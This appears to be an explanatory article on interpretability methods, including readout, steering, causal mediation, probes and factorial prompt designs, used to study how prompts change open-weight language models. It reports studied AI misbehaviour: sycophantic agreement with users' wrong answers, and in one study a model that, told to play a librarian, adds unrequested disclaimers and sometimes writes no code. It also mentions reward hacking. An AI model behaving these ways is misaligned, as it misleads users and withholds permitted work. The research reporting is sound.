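# Testing what prompts change inside open-weight language models

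## What is tested, and why it takes access to the weights

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its predictions depend on the prompt, which includes the user's question, the tone of the request, any role the prompt assigns to the model, and any opinions the user reveals. Changing the tone, role or opinions can change the answer even when the question stays the same. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters (its weights), researchers can do more than compare the answers. They can record the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer, look there for something that might explain the difference, and alter it while the model runs to see whether the answer changes.

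*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) starts with a four-choice science question given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters. The model correctly chose (D), helium. When the prompt also included the user remark "I believe the answer is (B)", the model chose (B), hydrogen. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means that a model agrees with the user even when that makes its answer less accurate.

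Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the model flips, so their example doesn't show how often this happens. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put a randomly chosen wrong opinion before multiple-choice questions and found that seven open models of similar size agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. A model guessing at random among four options would agree 25% of the time, so the opinion explains much, but not all, of the agreement.

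The helium and hydrogen runs use the same weights, and their prompts differ in only one sentence. What did that difference change inside the model between the prompt and the answer?

### From prompt to answer

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has several thousand numbers and the stack has 32 layers.

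In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other token positions, and then a network called a multilayer perceptron processes each position separately. Both read from the residual stream, a running vector at each position, and add their results to it. The value of this vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

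Attention lets a position draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. This helps researchers because, if the user's opinion affects the answer, information about it has to reach the final position at some layer, and they can search the layers for it.

Most open-weight models come in two versions. Pre-training produces a base model, which learns to continue a huge body of text and, as Anthropic describes it, learns to simulate characters of every sort in the process. Post-training then teaches it to play one character, a helpful assistant, which yields the instruction-tuned version that people chat with. Researchers who have both versions can test which stage an effect comes from. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this by copying activations between the base version of the open model OLMo 2 and a fine-tuned one. Copying activations at the positions after the text the models were reading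 carried over the difference in behaviour from layer 12 on, while copying them at the positions of the text itself did not carry it over at any layer. In OLMo 2, then, fine-tuning seems to have changed what the model does with a text much more than how it encodes it. The result was less clear-cut in a second model, Apertus, where the text positions also contributed in the earlier layers.

### Concepts as directions

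An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and interpreting its coordinates one by one is hopeless. Most of the work on prompt effects relies instead on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents concepts as directions in that space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes an activation h as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where each c is the vector for one concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the directions to sliders, which each new input sets to different positions.

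To find the position of one slider, the researcher computes a projection. For an activation h and a direction v of length 1, the projection is

p = h · v

that is, multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. Take a toy activation with three entries, h = (2, 1, 0), and the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), whose length is 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Then

p = (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) + (0 × 0) = 2.0

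If a reworded prompt moves the activation to (3, 1, 0), the projection rises to 2.6, and the study would report a shift of 0.6 along v. The projection discards differences perpendicular to v, so the activation (2, 1, 9) also projects to 2.0, although it is far from (2, 1, 0).

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features that way. The strong version is false, since Mistral 7B and GPT-2 small, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the failed feature wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues would prefer researchers to state the claim for one feature, in one model, at one location inside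 it, over one set of texts. That seems right, and it is useful to read every result in this area as a claim of that kind.

Their survey also shows how much the choice of feature matters. In a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, linear probes (simple classifiers that look for a direction) could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When the probes classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead, accuracy reached 99%. Anyone who stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

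### Three claims that come apart

*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) distinguishes three things a study might show. Behavioural sensitivity means the model's answers change when the prompt changes. Readout means a researcher can detect the concept from the activations without changing them. Control means changing the activations along the concept's direction changes the behaviour. None of these implies the next.

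Suppose a shop uses a model to decide on refunds. A researcher writes a hundred complaints twice, once calmly and once angrily, with the same facts in each pair. The model grants 40 refunds to the calm complaints and 70 to the angry ones. The model is sensitive to the rewording, but the cause may not be a direction in its activations that represents anger. Perhaps the angry complaints mention lawyers more often and the model is responding to that word.

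Suppose the researcher finds a direction on which the angry letter scores higher than its calm twin in 95 of 100 pairs, so readout works. A model trained to predict text is likely to represent anger, because angry writers continue differently from calm ones, but it may not use that representation when it decides on refunds. Adding the direction while the model processes the calm letters could therefore leave the count at 40.

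Or it could raise the count to 70. That would show control as well, since a push along this direction produces refunds. Anger still might not explain the original difference, because the letters may barely push along this direction and may get nearly all their effect through the word "lawyer".

Both gaps occur in real models. Walsh and Barkett studied a finding from behavioural economics that people take different risks after a loss that is still open on paper than after one they have settled. Rewording prompts to describe a loss as open or settled did change models' answers, but not in the pattern seen in humans. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, they found a direction in the activations that scored the settled case higher than the open one in 91.1% of 756 held-out pairs. Adding that direction to the activations did not change the median wager or the median risk rating at any strength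 they tried. They note that this test covered one model, one layer and one way of adding the vector, so a different intervention might still work.

*Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) gives an example of a direction that can control a behavior without explaining how prompts change it. Persona prompts shifted the empathy scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and other models, and so did pushing activations along an empathy direction. But the change that the persona prompts made inside the models aligned only weakly with that direction, so most of the change lay in other directions.

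### Mediation

The refund case needs one more test, which asks whether the prompt's effect passes through the direction. Statisticians call this mediation. There is a cause (the prompt), an effect (the behaviour), and between them an internal variable, the mediator, that may carry some of the influence. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues measure the mediator's share by its indirect effect:

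IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the prompt, m is a measure of behaviour and z is the mediator. The first term is the behaviour when the model runs normally and z takes its natural value, z₁. The second is the behaviour for the same prompt when the researcher forces z to another value, z₂; "do" denotes this intervention.

In the shop, x is an angry letter and z is the projection on the anger direction. The researcher keeps the angry letters and resets the projection to the value it has for their calm twins. If refunds fall from 70 to 45, the indirect effect is 25 refunds, out of a total prompt effect of 30. If they stay at 70, the direction carries none of it, however well it did at readout and control. (In a real network the shares need not add up so neatly, because one route can mask or amplify another.)

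Mueller and colleagues trace the framework to 2001 work by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) brought it to language models, using gender bias as the test case.

Chen and colleagues used mediation on the helium question. They ran the model on the plain prompt, saved each layer's activation at the final position, and copied these one at a time into the same layer of the run with the user's opinion. After each copy, they subtracted the logit of the user's answer from that of the original answer and scaled the difference so that 0 means the copy changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. If the difference is +4 in the plain run, −2 in the opinion run and +1 after copying, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5.

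The score began to rise around layer 12 when the prompt included the user's opinion. A comparison set of prompts expressed no opinion and only swapped the letters on two of the options, so that the model's answer changed for a good reason. On those prompts, the score stayed near zero until layer 17. So the user's opinion reaches the final position several layers before the model settles on an answer, and then biases the choice.

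Wang and colleagues also copied activations from the plain run into the opinion run, which reduced sycophancy, and from the opinion run into the plain run, which induced it. For Llama, they did this at layer 32, the last layer. The activation there is close to being the finished answer, so I put much less weight on this result as an explanation of how the opinion enters the model's computation.

 It shows that the last layer determines the output, which nobody doubted.

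Copying a whole activation changes everything in it at once, so it can show at which layer the opinion matters but not whether a particular concept, such as deference or warmth, is responsible for the effect. To test that, the researcher has to change one direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### What the weights make possible

Someone who can only send text to a model and receive text back can establish behavioural sensitivity very thoroughly. They can't test readout, because the activations never leave the developer's servers, or control and mediation, which require changing activations in the middle of a run. For example, Walsh and Barkett's prompt-only data cover 25 models, but their readout and steering (adding a direction to the activations) cover only Gemma, which they ran on their own machine.

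Researchers can run these tests on modest equipment. Chen and colleagues ran each analysis on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory, and no job took more than four hours. For larger models, researchers can use shared services such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, which hosts open-weight models and lets users read and edit their activations remotely. Lincroft and colleagues built their teaching tool on it. Downloaded weights also stay fixed, so another group can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model.

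The tests need access to a model's activations, which outsiders usually get by running a model whose weights are published. Developers also have this access to their own closed models. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes readout and steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but nobody outside the company can rerun those experiments on that model.

As a result, most of the independent evidence comes from models smaller than the leading closed ones. Chen and colleagues studied models with seven to nine billion parameters and say that larger ones are untested. Anthropic's work on the Assistant Axis, a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from the other roles it can play, used open models with 27, 32 and 70 billion parameters.

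Model family, as well as size, can limit how far a result generalises. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how many layers change noticeably when a model receives a system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's first message. Prompts that assigned a persona changed 81.5% of the layers in Llama-3.1-70B and 33.0% in Qwen-2.5-72B. These models are almost the same size, so a result from one may not hold even for a similar-sized model from another family, let alone for a closed model whose activations outsiders cannot inspect.

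## Measuring the prompt effect and choosing which hypotheses to test

Llama and Qwen models of almost the same size differ a lot in how many layers a persona prompt changes, so their behaviour may well differ too. Behaviour is also much easier to measure than activations. Before looking for a direction, a researcher therefore needs to know whether the model shows the effect, how large it is, and which part of the prompt produces it. Without this check, the researcher risks trying to explain an effect the model doesn't show.

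### Emotional tone

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, placed one emotional sentence before otherwise unchanged benchmark questions. GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, wrote the sentences. Each had five to eight words and expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise without changing the facts of the question. One angry example was "I am absolutely furious about this situation!" The questions came from six benchmarks covering school mathematics, mixed hard reasoning, medical exams, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations. The open-weight models Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered them at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose the most probable token at every step.

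Accuracy barely changed in most combinations of model and task. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, Llama scored 95.00% without a prefix and between 94.62% and 95.12% with one. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so the standard error of a score near 95% is about 0.6 points, which is larger than any of Llama's shifts. GPT-OSS, a fourth model that Zhao and colleagues added for this comparison, had the largest drop on GSM8K, from 94.67% to 92.87% after an angry sentence.

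SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions, was the exception. The shifts there spread more widely, but the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Stronger wording ("I am extremely angry" in place of "I am angry") made little difference on the medical questions. Four graduate students also wrote their own versions of the emotional sentences for 250 medical questions, 219 of which had usable answer keys, and Qwen3-14B scored about the same with theirs as with GPT-4o's.

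An average near zero can hide gains and losses that cancel. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) therefore reports both the mean change from baseline and the mean size of the change regardless of sign. If one persona raises accuracy by 4% and another lowers it by 4%, the first is 0 and the second is 4%. Zhao and colleagues found some sign of cancellation in their data. They trained a small network to pick an emotion for each question, and it matched or beat the average of the fixed emotions on five benchmarks. The comparison is fairly lenient, but it suggests that part of the variation depends on the question.

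Their GSM8K results also show a larger effect when they both paraphrased the question and added emotion. Accuracy then fell by 1.3 to 7.8 points, depending on the model and the emotion. They attribute the drop to the paraphrasing, which can easily damage a word problem. But they give no score for neutral paraphrases, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the emotion.

These shifts are small next to the effect of a user's wrong opinion, which makes sense because an opinion, unlike an outburst, names an answer. Accuracy on questions with one right answer may also be a poor measure of the effect of tone. Zhao and colleagues say that longer conversations, open-ended writing and safety-related dialogue might show larger effects.

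### Roles

Role prompts can change a model's accuracy as well as its tone, although the effects vary a lot. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks with checkable answers. Telling a model that it was an expert in the relevant field helped, or made no significant difference, on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, should have had no effect, but they lowered scores by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure uses the lowest score among twelve names or six colours, so a typical name does much less harm. A study that compares "You are Dr Smith, a cautious physician" with no role can't attribute the difference to caution, because the name or the profession could also have caused it.

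The sign of the effect depends on the task. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that even a minimal expert role lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. A safety-monitor role raised refusals on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, from 53.2% to 70.9%. In models that had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, every role, expert or random, raised scores on reasoning, coding and science questions, whether or not it fitted the question. The longer prompt is the likely cause, so a direction for "expertise" would be the wrong thing to look for.

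*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) is the best example of a difference between models. The researchers gave twelve programming tasks to two closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and ran each task five times with each system prompt. One system prompt described the life of a research librarian called Linnea and didn't mention coding. Claude passed 92% of the test cases without a role and 67% as Linnea, while GPT-5.5 went from 97% to 95%. In 55 of its 60 answers as Linnea, Claude included a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer", and in 12 it wrote no code. GPT-5.5 did neither. The difference between models was significant in a preregistered test, but the researchers counted the disclaimers only after noticing them, so that count is exploratory.

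Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model's persona effects predict another's in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They used seven pairs of open base and post-trained models with seven to nine billion parameters, and 57 attributes such as gender and stated tolerance for risk. For each attribute, they estimated a multiplier for how much post-training strengthens or weakens its effect on the model's answers. They then used the multipliers from one pair to predict the effects in another. In 40 of 42 such transfers, these multipliers predicted worse than a single multiplier applied to all attributes, even after rescaling. The difference was significant in 29 transfers.

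They also used the effects measured in one model to predict those in another, without reference to a base model. The median score was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting no effect. Rescaling the effects measured in the target model's own base version did better, with scores of 0.62 to 0.79. Another model's results are therefore a reasonable guide to what is worth trying, but researchers still have to reproduce the effect in the exact model whose internals they plan to study, with the wording, chat format and task they will use there. If the effect doesn't appear, they need another effect or another model.

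### Building the comparison

In the refund shop example, angry complaints won 70 refunds out of 100 and calm ones won 40. The angry and calm versions of each letter should have the same facts and request, and be about the same length. A third version with an irrelevant sentence in place of the anger is also useful, because any added text may have an effect, as the random roles did.

It also helps to check that the manipulation has the effect it is named for. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), the only text that differed between agents was a description of the agent's attitude to risk, which never mentioned the foraging game they would play. Before the main study, the researchers tested eight descriptions, from risk-averse to risk-seeking, on 50 agents each. They used each agent's 120 choices to estimate how much risk it accepted.

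One wording isn't enough to measure a prompt's effect, because the result can depend on the wording. In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues measured how deeply models take on characters such as Voldemort. One of their probes, which asked a fine-tuned model to step out of character and describe itself, scored 0.80 with a leading question and 0.00 with an open one. They now use the open versions for all their main results. Zhou and colleagues also found that multipliers re-estimated for a reworded prompt predicted better than the old ones in all six model pairs they tested.

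A little arithmetic shows why more runs don't solve this. Suppose the effect of anger varies from one wording to the next with a standard deviation s, and the study uses k wordings. However often the model runs on each prompt, the standard error of the average effect can't fall below

s / √k

If s is 10 points, a study with one wording has a standard error of at least 10 points, and a study with ten wordings can get down to about 3.

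Paraphrases can also reveal that a description works as an instruction. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three text games with the same structure of choices but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. Three models played the games under ten personas, for 1,890 sessions in all. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much variation as the persona in how often the models read documents, talked to characters or ran tests. The personas that kept their effect across stories tended to be those whose wording pointed to an available action. One preferred learning through conversation, and the games offered a "talk" option. When the researchers replaced such words in one persona with abstract ones but kept its psychological content, its consistency across stories fell by 95%. Someone looking for a sociability direction in those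 models might instead have found a direction that represents mentions of talking.

Scrambling is the opposite test: it keeps the words but shuffles their order, which destroys most of the meaning. If a scrambled angry message still wins refunds, particular words are probably responsible. If it doesn't, the words alone aren't enough, but the test can't show whether tone, information or an implied request made the difference, because shuffling destroys all three.

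To separate two candidate causes, researchers cross them in a factorial design. Suppose the shop writes every complaint in four versions, calm or angry, with or without a mention of a lawyer, and grants the following numbers of refunds:

| | No lawyer | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 40 | 65 |
| Angry | 45 | 70 |

The lawyer adds 25 refunds in both rows, and anger adds 5 in both columns. The interaction, which measures whether anger has a larger effect when a lawyer is present, is (70 − 65) − (45 − 40) = 0. The lawyer accounts for 25 of the 30 refunds in the original gap, so the direction to look for is one that represents legal threat.

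A study also needs a measure that can register a partial effect. Zhou and colleagues use the model's log odds, which they read from its probabilities for answers A and B:

d = ln[p₁(A) / p₁(B)] − ln[p₂(A) / p₂(B)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities under the two prompts. If the first prompt gives A a 75% chance and the second gives it 60%, d = ln 3 − ln 1.5 = 0.69. At temperature zero, the model answers A both times and the study records no effect. This may have hidden some of the influence of emotion in the benchmark scores. Log odds suit questions with one-token answers. For anything longer, such as a sequence of tool calls, the researcher has to run each prompt many times at a normal temperature and count outcomes.

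The measure should also show whether the change is in the direction the hypothesis predicts. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, had three small open models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or leaves it undecided. One of their measures counts the items whose label changes between prompts. Another tests whether a prompt that stresses contradiction leads the model to identify more of the true contradictions. A prompt that only makes answers noisier raises the first measure but not the second.

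Finally, the study should score what the model does as well as its tone. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that telling models to be agreeable sharply raised their self-rated agreeableness on a questionnaire (a regression coefficient of 3.95). The same kind of prompt had no detectable effect (0.03, p = 0.67) on sycophancy, measured by whether a model dropped its answer to a moral dilemma when the user disagreed.

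Berczi and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, given some biographical examples, introduced itself as Lord Voldemort but declined to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. With a two-sentence system prompt, it introduced itself in much the same way but gave the advice. A researcher who scored only the introductions would treat these as the same effect and extract a direction for a manner of speaking.

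### Six messages about a broken tool

Santana and Vico (2026) combined many of these controls in one experiment, described in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*. They gave the open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B 50 tasks that required a command-line tool, but the tool was broken and returned the same error every time. The model kept failing, and its uncertainty about the next token rose. They call this state "functional collapse." Once the model had tried at least five times and its uncertainty was well above baseline, it received a message in the user's turn. Each task ran once under each of six conditions, for a total of 300 runs.

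| Condition | Message | Gave up | Mean attempts | Attention to message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 8% | 33.2 | n/a |
| B | A "System notice" that the command gave no output, perhaps because of permissions or a faulty setup, and that another approach is possible | 8% | 33.4 | 0.25 |
| C | A personal message: I can see this is difficult, it isn't your fault, you can stop or try something else, either is fine | 36% | 26.7 | 0.43 |
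| D | The words of C in random order | 8% | 33.3 | 0.55 |
| E | The content of B in the first person ("I notice...") | 12% | 32.7 | 0.30 |
| F | The content of C as an impersonal "System notice" | 14% | 31.0 | 0.47 |

Conditions B, C, E and F form a two-by-two factorial design. One factor is whether the content is technical or "relational". Santana and Vico use "relational" to mean acknowledging the difficulty, removing blame, offering a choice and accepting either outcome. The other factor is whether the message comes from an "I" or from an impersonal system.

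Only condition C clearly changed what the model did. It gave up on 18 of 50 tasks there and on 4 of 50 with no message. If the two sets of runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 50 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 50) = 0.078

so the difference is 28 points, with a 95% interval from about 13 to 43. Because both conditions used the same tasks, a paired test is more appropriate, and it uses only the tasks that ended differently. The possible splits run from 14 tasks abandoned only in C and none only in A, to 18 and 4. The exact p value therefore lies between 0.0001 and 0.004. Chance is a poor explanation, but the effect could be anything from modest to very large.

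Each condition had only one text, so k is 1 in the s / √k rule, and the 50 tasks provide little evidence about other wordings. A paraphrase of C might produce 36% or 15%.

Santana and Vico conclude that the effect requires both the relational content and the first-person voice. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that C works. On abandonment, the interaction is

(C − F) − (E − B) = (36 − 14) − (12 − 8) = 18 points

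which is not significant (p = 0.107). If the two factors simply added up, C would come out at 8 + 4 + 6 = 18%, half of what they observed, but with 50 tasks the interval around the interaction runs from about −2 to 38 points. It would take something like 130 tasks to detect an interaction of this size reliably. On the number of attempts, the interaction is significant, though only just (p = 0.046). That result deserves some caution. The original hypothesis concerned reward hacking, meaning attempts to cheat the task, which hardly occurred in any condition, and Santana and Vico then recast it as a hypothesis about persistence. Attempts and abandonment also overlap, since a model that gives up stops trying.

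Relational content and first-person voice both have significant main effects on abandonment (p = 0.006 and 0.005) and on attempts (p = 0.0003 and 0.039). Most of each effect comes from C. Averaged over the factorial, relational content adds 15 points of abandonment and the first person adds 13, but without the other factor, they add only 6 and 4 points.

The abandonment figures include every task, whether or not the trigger fired. Santana and Vico's attention analysis required tasks on which it fired in all five message conditions, and only 36 of the 50 qualified. The model may therefore never have seen a message in some of the runs counted as "C" or "F", which would make the true effect of reading one somewhat larger than the table shows.

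### Attention and emotion probes

Santana and Vico also measured how strongly the last 50 generated tokens attended to the message in the model's last full-attention layer. All ten pairwise differences between the five messages were significant. The scrambled text received the most attention but changed nothing, while C ranked third. A researcher who assumed that the most attended message was the most influential would therefore have been wrong. Santana and Vico think attention follows how unusual the text is.

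The second internal measure used eight linear probes, which Santana and Vico trained to recognise emotions such as desperation, calm and resignation from the model's activations on 10,000 short stories. They make no claim that the model feels anything. On the 44 tasks where both relational messages had arrived, they averaged the probe scores over the ten steps after the message. By their account, F tracks C on seven of the eight probes. Three of them show the pattern:

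| Probe | B | C | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned | 0.63 | 1.20 | 0.63 | 1.24 |
| Calm | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Desperate | 0.40 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

F moves the resignation and calm probe scores at least as far as C does, yet the model gave up on only 14% of tasks in F. If those scores reflected the cause of giving up, F should have made the model give up about as often as C did. So the state that the probes detect doesn't seem to be enough to make the model give up.

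This conclusion is tentative. On desperation, F covers only about half the distance from B to C, so the evidence against a desperation explanation is weaker than the seven-of-eight summary suggests. F's effect on behaviour is also uncertain, because the difference from B is 6 points with an interval from roughly −6 to 18.

The larger problem is that the probes may not transfer. They reached 99.3% accuracy on stories, but Santana and Vico applied them to a model struggling to use a command line, and they list this shift as a limitation. With probes at the last token of the context, the order of the conditions stayed similar, but the differences between them shrank. A probe may also respond more to the situation in the text, such as being let off a duty, than to an emotion.

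Santana and Vico describe processing in stages, in which attention is necessary for the probe shift and the probe shift is necessary for the behaviour. Their experiment can't establish this because they read activations but never changed them. Another study, which gave Qwen 3.5 impossible coding problems, did intervene. In Walsh and Barkett's terms, Santana and Vico showed behavioural sensitivity and readout but did not test control.

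They acknowledge most of the other weaknesses. The model is small and has an unusual architecture, with 24 layers of linear attention, which needs less compute, and only eight of standard attention. Each run contained a single message. One person, who knew the conditions, judged the model's final words before it gave up and found all 43 of them coherent, which is some evidence against the idea that C worked by confusing the model.

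### From contrasts to directions

Each comparison in the experiment counts against a particular explanation. The scrambled message D used the words of C and left abandonment at 8%, so the words alone don't produce the effect. The technical notice B also left it at 8%, which suggests that a diagnosis and a hint are not enough. F tests the role of task information better than B does, because it explicitly states that the tool isn't responding, as C does. It still produced much less abandonment than C. E shows that a first-person voice with technical content isn't enough either.

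The remaining explanation is some combination of warmth, permission and personal address. The "content" factor mixes reassurance with permission to quit, because both relational messages mention stopping while both technical ones mention only trying something else, so the design can't separate the two effects.

Santana and Vico point out a similar problem with the comparison of C and F. "You can stop if you want" is more direct than "The option to stop is available", so the model may have stopped more often in C because the permission was clearer, rather than because of the "I". Several of its final messages in C amount to "Understood, I'll stop", which fits this reading but also fits the personal one.

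The table lists five explanations for an effect like C's. Each predicts different behaviour and would require the researcher to look for a different direction.

| Explanation | Behavioural prediction that separates it | Direction to extract |
|---|---|---|
| Persona shift: the message moves the model away from its default assistant character | The model also changes on unrelated questions in the same conversation, and an easy-going role that never mentions stopping has the same effect | The Assistant Axis, or a persona vector: the difference between activations on responses that show a trait, such as giving up easily, and responses that don't |
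| Emotion concept: the message raises a representation of calm or lowers one of desperation | Reassurance raises abandonment even when the message asks the model to continue, and cold permission does little | Emotion-concept vectors for calm and desperation, checked on tool-use text as well as stories |
| Perceived permission: the model takes stopping to be allowed | A curt "You may stop" works as well as a kind one, and kindness without permission does nothing | The difference between prompts that allow stopping and prompts that require persistence, with tone held equal |
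| Task information: the model learns that the tool won't recover | A flat statement that the tool is permanently down raises abandonment, and the effect of C disappears if the model already knows this | The difference between permanent and temporary tool failures, with no mention of stopping |
| Surface wording: particular words or phrases trigger the behaviour | Scrambled text keeps the effect, or paraphrases with the same meaning lose it | The difference between texts with and without the phrase, as a comparison for every other direction |

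More than one of these explanations can be true. A kind message might make the model both more likely to treat stopping as allowed and more likely to write like someone resigned. The table is still useful because a direction from a contrast set that mixes two explanations will be hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher subtracted the model's activations on B from those on C and called the result a "relational" direction. It would combine reassurance, permission, first-person address and the news that the tool isn't responding. If adding it made the model give up, the researcher couldn't tell which of the four was responsible.

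The obvious next experiment needs no access to activations. It would use four messages, one for each combination of warm or cold tone, with or without permission to stop. All four would address the model as "you", and each would be written in about ten wordings. The warm message without permission might tell the model that the failure isn't its fault and ask it to keep trying. The cold message with permission might say only that it may stop.

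If the two messages with permission raise abandonment about equally, permission is the first direction to extract, and the emotion vectors serve as the comparison. If only the warm messages raise it, the emotion vectors come first and permission serves as the comparison. If abandonment rises only when a message combines warmth and permission, the researcher should be wary of relying on any single direction, and should extract the two separately before testing them together.

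## Methods for finding a candidate direction

Suppose the experiment with the four messages points to permission. The researcher now needs a vector that stands for permission. Most studies find one in five steps:

1. Write a contrast set, in which half the texts give permission, half don't, and as little else as possible differs.
2. Choose a layer and the token positions to read.
3. Run the model on every text and save the activations at those positions.
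4. Compute a direction from the saved activations.
5. Project new texts onto the direction and check that the ones that give permission score higher.

Writing the contrast set takes the most care. For *Persona Non Grata* (2026), researchers wrote 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits and matched the sentences in each pair for length, topic and structure. A pair for permission might be "You can leave the report unfinished if you like" and "You have to finish the report before you leave", both nine words long.

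Some researchers let the model write the texts. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) had the model answer questions under persona instructions that asked for either a trait or its absence, then compared its activations on the two sets of answers. Such texts resemble what the model produces in use. But if the instruction stays in the context while the researcher records activations, the direction may partly represent having received that instruction.

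### Difference of means

The simplest way to compute a direction is to subtract one average from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the mean activation of the texts with the concept and μ₋ is the mean of those without it. In a toy model with three coordinates, the means might be (3, 1, 0) with permission and (1, 1, 2) without:

v = (3, 1, 0) − (1, 1, 2) = (2, 0, −2)

Now suppose the third coordinate tracks text length, because the texts that give permission happen to be shorter. The researcher can project length out by taking u = (0, 0, 1) as the length direction and subtracting the part of v that lies along it:

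v′ = v − (v · u)u = (2, 0, −2) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 0)

The correction changes how individual texts score. For example, a text that gives no permission but is as short as the ones that do has activation (1, 1, 0). With v scaled to length 1, this text scores 0.71, exactly halfway between the average text with permission (2.12) and the average text without it (−0.71). On the corrected direction, it scores 1, which correctly matches the average text without permission.

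In a real model, no single coordinate represents only length, so the researcher has to estimate the length direction u from texts that differ only in length. If u overlaps with the direction for permission, projecting out u also removes some of the permission signal. Matching the lengths of the texts being compared is safer.

For difference of means to work, everything except the concept must average out between the two sets. The method doesn't require pairs and works with few examples, and it is the sensible default when the researcher intends to steer the model with the resulting direction.

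### Logistic-regression probes

A logistic-regression probe learns to predict whether a text contains the concept:

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training finds the weights w and constant b whose predictions best fit the labels, and w is used as the direction. The length of w does not indicate how far to steer, so *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) scales w to length 1 and multiplies it by the difference between the two class means along w. Adding the resulting vector once gives the average activation for texts without the concept the same score as the average activation for texts with it.

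A probe and a difference of means can point in quite different directions, because a probe also takes account of how much activations vary within each class. The Fisher discriminant, a close relative of the logistic probe, has a formula that makes this visible:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within the classes. Suppose the means differ by (2, 1), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25 inside each class. The discriminant is then (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). It lies almost entirely along the second coordinate, although the means differ more along the first. For detection this makes sense, since a difference of 1 is two standard deviations on the second coordinate, while a difference of 2 is only one on the first. For steering it is less attractive, because a push along (0.5, 4) moves the activation mostly along a coordinate that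 the concept itself changes less.

Probes also overfit easily. Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so with only 144 training texts, a plane can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training texts is therefore not evidence that the probe has found the concept. A probe is a good choice for detecting a concept when the researcher has many labelled texts, penalises large weights, and tests the probe on new texts.

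### Principal components across many concepts

Both methods need the researcher to name the concept in advance. Principal component analysis (PCA) can instead show how a whole family of concepts differs. The researcher computes a mean activation m₁, m₂, … for each concept, subtracts their overall mean m̄, and looks for the unit vector v that makes

Σₖ [v · (mₖ − m̄)]²

as large as possible. This is the first principal component, the line along which the concepts spread out most. Researchers compared 275 roles in this way in the work on the Assistant Axis.

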